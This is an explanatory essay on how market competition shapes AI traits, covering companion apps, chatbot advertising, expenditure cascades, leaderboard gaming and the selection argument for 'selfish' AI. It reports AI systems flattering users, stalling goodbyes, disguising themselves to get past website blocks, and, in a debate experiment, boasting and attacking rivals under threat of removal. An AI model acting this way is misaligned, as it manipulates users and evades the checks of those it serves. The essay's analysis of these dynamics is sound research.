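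The conversations themselves can still be worthwhile. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. For someone with nobody to talk to, half an hour with a companion may replace half an hour of feeling lonely rather than time with friends. A measure of engagement would count both cases the same, so a limit on total time could hurt the people who benefit most. A rule against obstructing goodbyes would avoid this problem.

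### Advertising and subscriptions

How much a company wants people's time depends on how it gets paid, and advertising has given chatbot companies a new reason to want it. OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August their annualized revenue was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December, the company's finance chief put the figure at $3 billion after a surge on Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

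OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October. Three billion dollars a year is about $2.50 for each of them, so most users' time isn't yet worth much to advertisers. A video app can show another advertisement every few minutes, so each extra minute brings in money. But an advertisement in a chatbot is worth most when someone is deciding what to buy, and an hour of talk about a bad day at work may be worth nothing. Advertising in chatbots may therefore do more to bias advice than to prolong conversations.

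In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) model a company that offers several plans and chooses the quality, advertising and price of each. Advertisements make the AI's answers less useful, for example by steering a recommendation towards a sponsor or making users reluctant to share private details. But better answers make advertisements more valuable, so advertising can fund a decent service for people who would otherwise get none.

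Other users can also be worse off, including those who never see an advertisement. In the model, the company makes its middle plans worse than they would be without advertising. Subscribers to the best plan then have a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service. Ji and colleagues find that users as a group can do best when advertising is limited but not banned, because a ban also removes the money that pays for quality.

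Advertising doesn't always encourage quality, however. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) describes a case in which higher advertising profits lead a platform to give more content to people who pay little. Improving that content then makes the cheap plan more tempting to people who would have paid for an expensive one, so the platform invests less in quality. Both models describe a company without competitors, so they show how advertising changes what a company wants from its users, but not whether a rival would make it behave better or worse.

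Subscriptions weaken the link between time spent and revenue. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same amount whether she uses the chatbot for one hour or fifty, and fifty hours cost the company more in computing. OpenAI's original advertising plan let free users avoid advertisements by accepting fewer messages a day. A company trying to maximize the time they spent would be unlikely to offer that option.

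But a subscription differs slightly from the fixed price in Ichihashi and Kim's model because people decide every month whether to renew, so a company wants them to feel they would miss the product. For an assistant that does people's work, the surest way is probably to do the work quickly and well, since a rival is easy to try and a wrong answer can be expensive. For a companion app, it may be to make users feel attached. Replika sells subscriptions, yet almost a third of its replies in De Freitas and colleagues' audit were attempts to stop the user from leaving.

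A company can also choose which kind of engagement to measure. Return visits are a better target than long conversations, because a user who gets a short, accurate answer has a reason to come back. But return visits are not a reliable sign of quality, since the people who discussed their conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were also more willing to return to the model that flattered them.

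## Expenditure cascades: how one party's upgrade presses on the next

Two apps that compete for the same half hour of a user's time put direct pressure on each other. An upgrade can also affect people who don't compete directly with whoever made it, if everyone responds to whoever is just ahead of them. When each group's spending raises what the next group feels it must spend, economists call the chain an expenditure cascade.

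Frank, Levine and Dijk set out the theory in *Expenditure Cascades* (2014). They assume that people judge what they need by what those just above them on the income scale spend. A middle-income family may notice a slightly richer friend's new kitchen, and that friend may have noticed someone else's. The idea goes back to the economist James Duesenberry, who argued in 1949 that frequent contact with better goods makes people want them.

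In a simple version of the model, each group's spending depends partly on its own income and partly on the group above:

spending = (1 − *m*) × *k* × own income + *m* × spending of the group above

Here *k* is the share of income people would spend if they compared themselves with nobody, and *m* is how much the comparison matters. Suppose *k* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.5, so each group matches half of any rise in spending by the group just above it. The richest group has nobody above it, so it spends 80% of its income. Its income then rises from 1,000 to 1,125, and nobody else's changes.

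| Group | Income | Spending before | Spending after | Rise in spending | Saving before | Saving after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest | 1,000, then 1,125 | 800 | 900 | 100 | 200 | 225 |
| Second | 900 | 760 | 810 | 50 | 140 | 90 |
| Third | 800 | 700 | 725 | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| Fourth | 700 | 630 | 642.5 | 12.5 | 70 | 57.5 |

Together, the four groups spend 187.5 more but earn only 125 more, so their total saving falls from 510 to 447.5. The fourth group saves less because of spending by people it may never have met. Some of the extra spending buys things people enjoy for their own sake, so it isn't all waste.

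The rises shrink at each step because *m* is less than 1, so even an endless chain would add only 200 in total. If each group matched 80% of the rise above it, the four rises would be 100, 80, 64 and 51.2, and an endless chain would add 500.

### Evidence from households

Frank and his co-authors tested the theory by comparing places in the United States over the 1990s. Bankruptcies, divorces and long commutes tended to increase more where income inequality had grown more. All three are indirect signs of financial strain. For example, a family that can't afford a house near a good school may buy one further out and accept a longer commute.

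The pattern fits a cascade, but it has other possible causes. A large factory's closure could raise inequality, bankruptcies and divorces in the same county even if no one spent more to keep up with their neighbours. Divorce can also raise measured inequality, because it splits one household's income in two.

Evidence on what people buy is more relevant. Charles and Lundy (2013) compared 18 large American metropolitan areas and found that households spent more where inequality was high. Most of the extra money went on housing and food, and little on jewellery, cars or clothes. This fits the idea that people are trying to keep up with a local standard of normal life better than the idea that they are showing off. But rich residents also bid up land prices, so their poorer neighbours pay more for the same flat whether or not they compare themselves with anyone.

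*Do Expenditure Cascades Exist?* (Park, 2024) reviews research that found signs of cascades in three countries. In Britain, for instance, poorer households spent more on eating out when richer ones did, but this was not true of food eaten at home, which other people rarely see. Most of this research relied on ordinary changes in income and spending, which can have causes that affect rich and poor alike.

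Park's own test avoids some of that problem by using the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 under President George W. Bush, which favoured people with high incomes. Households with high tax bills increased their consumption by about $900 a quarter. If a cascade followed, poorer households should have increased their spending most in states with many rich residents, where they had more chances to see the new consumption. Park found no sign of this, and households closer to the rich on the income scale did not respond more than those further down.

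This is the best evidence against cascades, though it can't rule out weak ones. The $900 was about 4% of what the richer households consumed. If each group matched half of the rise in spending by the group above it, a household four steps down would spend about $56 more a quarter, which would be hard to detect. The state someone lives in is also a crude measure of whom they see. Schulz and Mayerhoffer (2023), in *A Network Approach to Expenditure Cascades*, show in a simulation that the pattern of who observes whom, including how segregated rich and poor are, significantly affects consumption. They think this may explain why the evidence is so mixed.

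Other explanations don't depend on households comparing themselves with others. Poorer American households may have borrowed more before the 2008 financial crisis because lenders became more willing to lend to them, partly with government encouragement. Straub (2019) estimates in *Consumption, Savings, and the Distribution of Permanent Income* that a household whose long-run income is 10% higher consumes only about 7% more, perhaps because richer people save for bequests, college fees or medical care in old age.

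Data on households at a single point in time can hardly distinguish Straub's model from a cascade. In the table, the richest group starts with 43% more income than the fourth and spends 27% more, while Straub's estimate implies 28%. When the rich get richer, total saving falls in a cascade but rises in Straub's model. In that model, the growth of inequality since the 1970s has lowered real interest rates by about one percentage point, roughly a third of their decline since the 1980s. Both forces could operate at once, but the fall in interest rates is easier to explain if the extra saving of the rich outweighed any saving lost to a cascade below them.

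### What would carry a cascade in AI

A cascade requires that people can tell they have fallen behind. They can see a neighbour's kitchen or car, but not the neighbour's AI agent or the better price it got. In Anthropic's market, people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice their worse deals, so comparison with others seems unlikely to push many consumers into upgrading. It might do so where people share their results, for example if a friend mentions saving $2,000 on the same model of car.

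Firms can detect the effect of a rival's upgrade by measuring their own losses, even if they can't see what the rival owns. A shop that loses a tenth of its orders knows within weeks, and a company that negotiates thousands of contracts can see its margins shrink. The shop may not know that a rival's new assistant is the cause. But unlike a consumer who buys one car every few years, it can try a better assistant on half of its visitors and compare the sales.

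One party's upgrade can harm another without giving it a new reason to upgrade. If each unit of lead over rivals is always worth the same amount, each firm chooses the same level of a trait whatever its rivals do. The firms waste money on a race, but no firm's upgrade causes the next. The same is true in Anthropic's market if the two agents' effects simply add up. In these cases, a loss matters mainly because it prompts someone to consider an upgrade that was already worth buying.

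An upgrade can even lead a rival to spend less. In the earlier Tullock contest example, companies A and B compete for a customer by sending messages. An upgrade that makes messages four times cheaper is worth 39 to the first company to get it but only 21 to the second. If the upgrade costs 30 per customer and B buys it, A does better to send fewer messages and accept a small share of the market than to buy it too. The cascade stops after one upgrade, and A ends up much worse off.

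There is little direct evidence on how often firms or consumers buy AI because their rivals have. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, describe technologies such as automated negotiation as "novel and largely unmeasured". Spending by AI developers is growing fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But each company would need more computers to serve more customers even without the other.

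A convincing test would resemble Park's. If a supplier launched a better sales assistant in some regions before others, for reasons unrelated to local competition, researchers could check whether shops without it began to spend more on AI once their rivals had it. They could also check whether the response spread to other shops, such as small ones that compete with the shops that responded.

### Does cheap catching-up end the race?

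AI gets cheaper so quickly that a follower seldom has to wait long to afford a rival's upgrade. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. That is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats their example of a test of PhD-level science, on which a score of 75% cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 in mid-2026. That is roughly a 750-fold fall, much steeper than the 47-fold fall the trend would imply over 18 months.

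If the price falls 13-fold a year, an upgrade that costs 30 today will cost 20 in about two months, and 2 about eleven months after that. The table shows how this affects the two companies in the message contest, with profits given per customer after paying for the upgrade.

| Cost of upgrade | Who buys it | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Neither | 25 | 25 |
| 30 | B only | 4 | 34 |
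| 20 | Both | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Both | 23 | 23 |

The falling price first makes the chain longer, because A can now afford to follow. The companies' joint profit is lowest at this point, at 10. After another eleven months the upgrade costs almost nothing and their profits have nearly recovered. So if there were only one upgrade, catching up would become cheap enough to end the race and undo most of the damage to the companies.

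But new upgrades keep arriving. If another makes messages four times cheaper again and costs 20, both companies buy it and return to a profit of 5, since only the ratio between their costs affects who wins. If this happens often enough, their profits never recover. Their total spending on messages stays at 50, but the customer receives 50 messages before any upgrade, 200 after both companies have the first and 800 after they have the second. A faster race could therefore harm customers even if the companies' costs stopped rising.

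The companies' position also depends on the price of the newest models, which the 13-fold figure doesn't describe. A shop that pays 100 a month for the best assistant could get the same quality a year later for about 8, but that quality may no longer match what its rivals use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running frontier models has been rising even as a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. It concludes that AI companies would struggle to keep an advantage unless they kept improving their models or offered better services around them.

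Whether a race ends therefore depends on whether there is a point past which more of the trait stops helping. Cheap AI can end a race over spelling, but it is less likely to end one over persuasiveness or bargaining skill while stronger models still bring an advantage. These traits may also get cheaper more slowly than answers to science questions. For instance, cheaper computing doesn't give a shop's rivals its record of which sales pitches worked on its customers.

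Inexpensive tools have not ended the dispute between websites and AI agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) traces how it escalated. Websites used to post a file that asked automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, and most complied. Some early AI agents ignored the file and disguised themselves, so websites blocked automated traffic more aggressively. Agents then began to operate ordinary browsers, sometimes with the user already logged in, which made them much harder to tell from people.

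The internet company Cloudflare offers a free tool that checks whether a visitor is human, so even a small website can strengthen its defences. Yet developers soon find a way around each new defence. Websites have added legal threats and bans to their technical barriers, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its access to Amazon's site.

Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Agent developers also have something to lose, because an agent that can't open a page fails at its task. The contest between them also harms other people, because websites often can't distinguish an agent comparing prices for a customer from a program copying the whole site, and may block both.

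### Who gets left behind

The household cascade spreads because people with lower incomes can still spend a little more by saving less or borrowing. With AI, some people may have no adequate agent, and others may have one much weaker than the other side's. Sharp and colleagues distinguish between inequalities in whether people can use an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run.

Falling prices help most with access. A free AI agent that fills in forms and finds benefits its user is entitled to is just as useful even if someone else has a better one. Sharp and colleagues expect a "good-enough" tier to serve many such purposes, although people also need to know how to use it. Those with little money may come to depend on it more than others, since they have fewer alternatives when it fails.

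Falling prices help customers less when their agents compete with a company's. Better planning or faster answers may remain limited to expensive subscriptions, and cheap ones may always be a year behind. A company can also spend what it saves on more agents. If the price of an agent falls 13-fold, a budget that used to buy 100 can buy 1,300, while someone disputing a phone bill still needs only one. The phone company could use the extra agents to search its records for arguments, test different offers or prolong thousands of disputes until customers give up.

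More agents don't always help. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which similar agents produced overlapping work, and adding more soon helped little. Several weaker but different agents sometimes did better than a single stronger one. A consumer group with a small budget might therefore combine a few cheap models from different developers and come closer to matching a large company than the difference in spending suggests.

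Pattison and colleagues accept that the user of a weaker agent is likely to lose out, but they leave open whether this is worse than the inequality people already face. Online platforms have much power over users who act alone, and even a mediocre agent could read the contract, compare other offers and threaten to leave. Against a company that already has expert negotiators, a consumer's first agent may narrow the gap, even if the company's next upgrade widens it again.

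One suggested remedy is to give everyone a basic agent. This could prevent the most expensive mistakes, such as the loss-making contracts that the weakest models accepted in Liang and Xu's experiment. But it wouldn't close the gap with the best agents, so people who wanted to get ahead would still have a reason to pay for a better one.

The other option is to pair agents only with others of similar ability. That would remove much of the reason to buy a better agent for haggling, because an upgraded agent would meet only opponents as good as itself. But pairing could also prevent good trades. A student with a cheap agent might never reach the buyer who would pay most for her bicycle, because that buyer's agent is too good to be paired with hers.

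## Which traits markets favour too much, and which too little

Falling prices affect who can afford a strong AI agent, but they don't determine what agents become good at. Developers can't improve everything at once, so they may have to choose between spending a month on accuracy and spending it on charm. A market overselects a trait when it pushes developers past the level that would be best for everyone affected, taken together, and underselects it when developers stop short of that level.

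### Five questions to ask about a trait

The following questions help to predict which way a market will err.

1. Is the prize fixed? Two agents haggling over a price divide a fixed sum, while an agent that adds up an invoice correctly takes nothing from anyone.
2. Does the gain depend on being better than rivals? If so, it disappears once they catch up.
3. Who bears the harm? Companies have more reason to protect paying customers than people who will never buy from them.
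4. Can the buyer see the trait before choosing? Buyers can't reward a quality or avoid a fault that they don't notice.
5. Do repeated dealings punish misuse of the trait? A shop that misleads a regular customer can lose years of business, but a souvenir seller who misleads a tourist loses very little.

The first two questions in the test are about the size of *b*, the value of a lead over rivals, relative to *a*, the value of the trait by itself, in the earlier model of positional competition. The third is about *h*, the harm to outsiders. The test needs the last two because the model leaves out what customers notice and remember.

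The buyer who chooses an AI system may not be the person it mostly affects, and being able to see a trait protects people only if they also choose the system. For example, a shop can measure its assistant's persuasiveness by counting sales, but this makes the shop want a more persuasive one.

When some traits are easier to notice than others, a market can favour the less valuable ones even without an arms race. Suppose a developer can spend a month making answers either more accurate, which is worth 10 to each user, or more pleasant to read, which is worth 5. Users notice 30% of the improvement in accuracy and 90% of the improvement in pleasantness, and they pay only for what they notice. The developer would earn 3 per user from accuracy and 4.5 from pleasantness, so it makes the answers more pleasant, although users would benefit more from accuracy. If better information let users notice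 50% of the improvement in accuracy, the developer would earn 5 per user from it and would choose accuracy instead.

### How a trait spreads

Developers who train a model on what wins sales or approval can spread a trait before any customer can choose, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery. This training strengthens whatever traits tend to accompany success, including ones the developer never wanted.

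Users also select traits when they choose between finished products. Two hypothetical assistants start with a million users each, one with a flattery level of 2 out of 10 and the other with a level of 6. If the more flattering one gains 10% more users every month while the other's user count stays the same, it has 52% of all users after a month and 76% after a year. Over that year, the average flattery level across users rises from 4 to 5, although neither developer has changed its assistant.

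Companies that lose users can shrink until they disappear, or they can copy whoever is winning. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of Microsoft, which replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Copying can change a market much faster than customers can by switching. If the developer of the less flattering assistant copied its rival, the average would jump to 6 at once. However, Conlon and Schwardmann saw no sign of such a shift in flattery since 2024.

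### What wins votes on a leaderboard

Public leaderboards offer an unusually large record of how people choose between models. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

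Style affects these votes. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, recalculated the rankings to remove the influence of answer length, headings, bold text and lists. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then tied for first place with a version of ChatGPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. This correction may go too far, because a longer answer sometimes contains more of what the user needs. The site's operators later added corrections for emojis and emotional tone because recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones (LMArena, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*).

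In 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on the LMArena leaderboard, where it reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users who tried the public version missed the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the leaderboard. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's match-ups, which showed that its answers were consistently longer and more engaging. Meta had labelled the model experimental, but many people assumed it was the public version. The episode suggests that a developer can tune a model to voters' tastes but may not want the result in its main product.

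*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million match-ups between 243 models and found that Meta had also tested 27 models privately on the site in the month before Llama 4's release. Companies could test several versions and publish only the best score. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the leaderboard.

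Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlapped. But a company that publishes only its higher score benefits from that noise. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard deviation of about 11. The highest of 27 such scores is on average two standard deviations too high, so Meta would have gained about 22 points by testing 27 identical models and publishing only the highest score. A 22-point lead means winning 53% of votes instead of 50%.

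LMArena puts the advantage lower, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. The paper's simulations suggested much larger gains, but its text gives inconsistent figures (about 100 points from 10 versions, and about 50 from 20). LMArena also points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary.

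Arena has since changed its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A company that shows a model early must confirm in writing that it will release the same one, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models. But it still lets companies test several versions and sends the private results only to them. Singh and colleagues had wanted it to publish every result and limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time.

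New votes remove luck from a score, but the score will still favour long, cheerful answers if the new voters like them. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena's operators said it was "a positive thing" if testing helped models suit millions of people's preferences. Whether they are right depends on how well a vote on one answer reflects what is good for the voter. Someone who asks for medical advice and votes a minute later doesn't yet know whether the advice was sound.

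Singh and colleagues also tested whether learning voters' tastes makes a model better in general. They trained models on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from the leaderboard. Raising that share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on requests from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. The gain still looks more like adaptation to one contest than general improvement.

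A higher rank may also reflect no difference in quality. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by test scores instead of votes. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Neighbours are bound to be close on a list of nearly 400 models, so the ranking as a whole can still reflect differences in quality. But a company that wins customers by moving up one place has probably gained a purely positional advantage.

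### Eight traits

The table applies the five questions to eight traits. The harm column lists who suffers if a market provides too much of the trait, or too little in the case of accuracy, calculation and ending conversations.

| Trait | Fixed prize? | Gain depends on rivals? | Who bears the harm? | Can the buyer see it first? | Do repeated dealings punish misuse? | Likely result | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
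| Persuasiveness | Mostly | Mostly | The audience and rivals | Yes, by testing | Sometimes in shops, rarely in campaigns | Too much | Fairly sure for campaigns, unsure for shops |
| Hard bargaining | Yes, if only price is at issue | Almost entirely | The other side | Businesses can, consumers hardly | Only if the parties meet again | Too much, mainly among businesses | Fairly sure |
| Flattery | Partly | Partly | Users and people close to them | They see the praise but not the error | Only if it is obvious | Too much, up to a limit | Fairly sure |
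| Response speed | Only if the first reply wins | Usually not | Hardly anyone | Yes | Rarely necessary | About right, except in races to reply first | Unsure |
| Calculation skill | No | Hardly | Anyone relying on a wrong answer | Yes, by testing | Yes, as errors come to light | About right | Fairly sure, but only from reasoning |
| Factual accuracy | No | Partly | Users and anyone they misinform | Often not | Late, if at all | Too little | Fairly sure for casual use |
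| Warmth | Partly | Partly | Users who become too attached | Yes | Rarely | Unclear, perhaps too much in companion apps | Unsure |
| Readiness to end a conversation | Yes, the hours in a day | Yes, rivals gain the time | Users | Not before joining | Weakly | Too little where time earns money | Fairly sure for companion apps |

The setting matters more for persuasiveness than for any other trait. A shop that oversells faces returns and bad reviews, but a political campaign needs support on only one day, from voters who can hardly tell true claims from false ones.

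When both sides in Anthropic's market had better agents, their advantages mostly cancelled out, which suggests that markets favour hard bargaining too much. But businesses are probably more likely to overinvest in it than consumers, who often can't tell that they got a bad deal.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether markets provide too much speed or calculation skill. A user who gets an answer in one second instead of ten saves nine seconds, even if everyone else does too. Speed becomes positional when the first freelancer to answer an advertisement gets the job, or when a faster persuader can fit more claims into a conversation, as AI did against elite debaters.

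Buyers can check an AI model's calculations much more easily than most of its factual claims. A company can run last year's accounts through a new model before buying it, while someone who asks a chatbot about a historical event may never find out that the answer was wrong. Accuracy is therefore probably in shorter supply in casual conversation than in software that businesses test before they pay for it.

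Warmth is different from flattery, since an assistant can be friendly while telling a user that she was wrong. Warmth also has benefits for negotiators and lonely people. Too much of it may lead some users to prefer the app to other people, but the experiments that found hints of this tested an AI that was sycophantic as well as warm.

De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps is fairly direct evidence that some apps do too little to let conversations end. But a chatbot that ended conversations as readily as possible would cut people off and be useless. A company that sells an assistant for office work has little reason to keep anyone talking.

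### Does competition breed selfish AI?

In 2023 Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a much broader argument from selection, that competition would tend to make the most influential AI agents selfish. By this he meant that they would act in ways that help them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intended to.

His argument begins with three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. A population must vary, new generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three, since companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that sell.

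The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes how the average level of a trait then changes. If copies keep the trait unchanged,

change in average trait = covariance of growth and trait / average growth

Of the two assistants, the one with a flattery level of 2 has a growth factor of 1, and the one with a level of 6 has a growth factor of 1.1. The covariance between flattery and growth is 0.1 and the average growth factor is 1.05, so average flattery rises by 0.1/1.05, or about 0.095, in the first month. The equation works for any trait, including accuracy, so it can't show by itself that the winners will be harmful.

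The argument therefore needs two further premises. One is that competition will overpower designers' intentions, because companies that keep people in charge will fall behind those that hand decisions to AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, competitive dynamics ranked among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. However, the experts were judging a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, rather than a race to flatter or haggle.

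The other premise is that selection rewards selfishness. Hendrycks compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that breaks it whenever the expected fine is smaller than the profit. The second agent has more options, so it should generally do better. Similarly, a product can spread by being useful or by only appearing useful.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by choosing which ones reproduce. Developers, customers and regulators can make similar choices about AI. Boudry and Friederich add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because people also breed fighting dogs and may want aggressive AI for war.

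They also describe how flying became safer in a competitive market. This fits the five questions well, because an airline's own customers die in a crash, everyone hears about it, and the airline needs people to fly again. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 led to costly settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. The harm from a flattering chatbot is much harder to see, because no investigator publishes a report and a user who loses a friend after bad advice may never connect the two.

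In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without that control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), quotes their warning that even if AI companies select for docility, the platforms that use their models may select for engagement or virality. Boudry replies that the harm would then come from human aims such as profit, as it did when tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes.

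This reply weakens the case that markets will produce power-hungry AI systems, but not the concern about overselection. People chose to make cigarettes addictive, and far too many people smoked them. A company can also choose an AI system carefully and still pick one that harms its users.

Boudry's better argument is that if many people choose AI systems for different reasons, the systems may develop in different directions, as dog breeds have. Nearly half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment did not choose the sycophantic AI, so there are customers for an honest assistant. Such variety helps less with a trait like persuasiveness, which almost every seller wants.

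*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that even careful breeders can fail, because they can test only a system's outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic faults. OpenAI's tests missed a milder fault, GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### Competing in front of a judge

Deliberate choice protects people only if whoever chooses can recognise good work. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied how AI agents behave when they compete with and without a judge. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discussed a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told them that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". In some debates, a fair judge commented after each round on qualities such as correctness and clarity.

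Another AI model scored the agents for boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on opponents and sycophancy. The researchers combined these four scores into a single over-competition score, where higher means worse behaviour.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
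| | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Open research questions | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Competition made the agents behave worse on every task, but the effect was much smaller when the question had a correct answer. This matches the difference between calculation skill and persuasiveness in the table of traits. An agent has less to gain from boasting if anyone can check its answer. The agents also drifted off topic in 80.7% of cases in the persuasive essays, compared with 14.7% in an ordinary debate and 9.1% when they competed in front of a fair judge.

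These agents were following instructions that described a fight for survival, so the experiment can't show how much pressure real markets exert. It also involved no customers and no training, so no trait spread from one generation of models to another. It is more useful as evidence that the same models can behave quite differently depending on who evaluates them and how.

Business customers that test an assistant on their own work before renewing a contract come closest to the fair judge. They can slow overselection because they won't renew a contract for a boastful or flattering system unless it also does the job. Their influence grows with their share of a developer's income, though the developer can still sell a more flattering version to everyone else.

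When Ma and colleagues used a judge that favoured certain agents whatever they wrote, the agents attacked each other less but became much more sycophantic. With the fair judge, accuracy on the factual questions fell from 0.20 to 0.10. The researchers suggest that the fair judge's comments may have discouraged the speculative guesses that agents needed to solve hard search problems. If so, customers who always reward clear, cautious answers could get less accurate ones.

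Having the agents judge each other by voting for the worst proposal also reduced over-competition. But as the rounds went on and fewer agents were left, those remaining voted more aggressively and increasingly gave opponents bad reviews to avoid elimination.

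## Agreements among competitors to hold back

The two shops end up with 45 each if both tune their sales assistants and 50 each if neither does. Neither shop will hold back alone, but they could agree to hold back together. Frank calls such a deal a positional arms control agreement, since it limits a contest for relative advantage much as a treaty limits weapons.

One of Frank's examples comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Hockey players skate without helmets when they can choose, yet in secret ballots they almost always vote for a rule requiring them. A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, which helps his team. Once all the players go without helmets, no team has an advantage and everyone is more likely to get hurt. In a column carried by the Taipei Times (2005), Frank argued that we may learn more about what people value from the rules they support than from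 their individual choices.

Competitors can't end a positional arms race just by understanding it. Frank (2021), in *Why Behavioral Economics Needs Behavioral Biology*, contrasts this problem with an ordinary mistake in reasoning, which a person can stop making on their own. Job candidates may all know that they are wasting money on interview suits, but each still does best to keep buying them until an enforceable agreement makes everyone cut back.

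Social norms can sometimes restrain competitors as a formal rule would. Two examples in Frank's chapter *Social norms as positional arms control agreements* (1998) are students' shunning of "nerds" and news organisations' tacit understanding not to dwell on lurid stories. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* explains that people enforce norms by disapproving of offenders and refusing to deal with them. Some people also obey out of conscience. But a norm that suits the competitors may be bad for everyone else. Students who shun a hard-working classmate protect their own rank but discourage learning.

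User complaints act as something like a norm for AI companies, as when many users objected after GPT-4o became more flattering. However, users can punish only what they notice, and in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, few people objected to the chatbot farewell that delayed their leaving the longest.

### What makes an agreement hold

In 1996 William Weld and John Kerry, rivals for a US Senate seat in Massachusetts, signed a contract to limit their spending. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Weld, Kerry Cap Spending*, each could spend up to $6.9 million, including at most $5 million on electronic and newspaper advertising and at most $500,000 of his own money. The contract had only two parties, and spending leaves invoices that the other side can ask to see. A court could enforce the contract, which also prohibited spending by outsiders to influence the election.

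The penalty for cheating must be larger when cheating is harder to detect. A shop that breaks its promise not to tune gains 5, so the expected penalty must be more than 5. If an auditor catches every breach, a fine of 6 is enough. If the auditor catches only one in ten, the fine must exceed 50, which is the total the shop would have earned by keeping its promise.

The shops can do without fines if each threatens to go back to tuning for good once it notices a breach. Suppose a breach goes unnoticed for *T* months. The cheat earns 5 extra in each of those months and 5 less in every month afterwards. If each month's earnings count for *δ* times as much as the previous month's, the gain is worth 5(1 − *δ*^*T*)/(1 − *δ*) and the later loss is worth 5*δ*^*T*/(1 − *δ*). Cheating therefore pays when

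*δ*^*T* < 1/2

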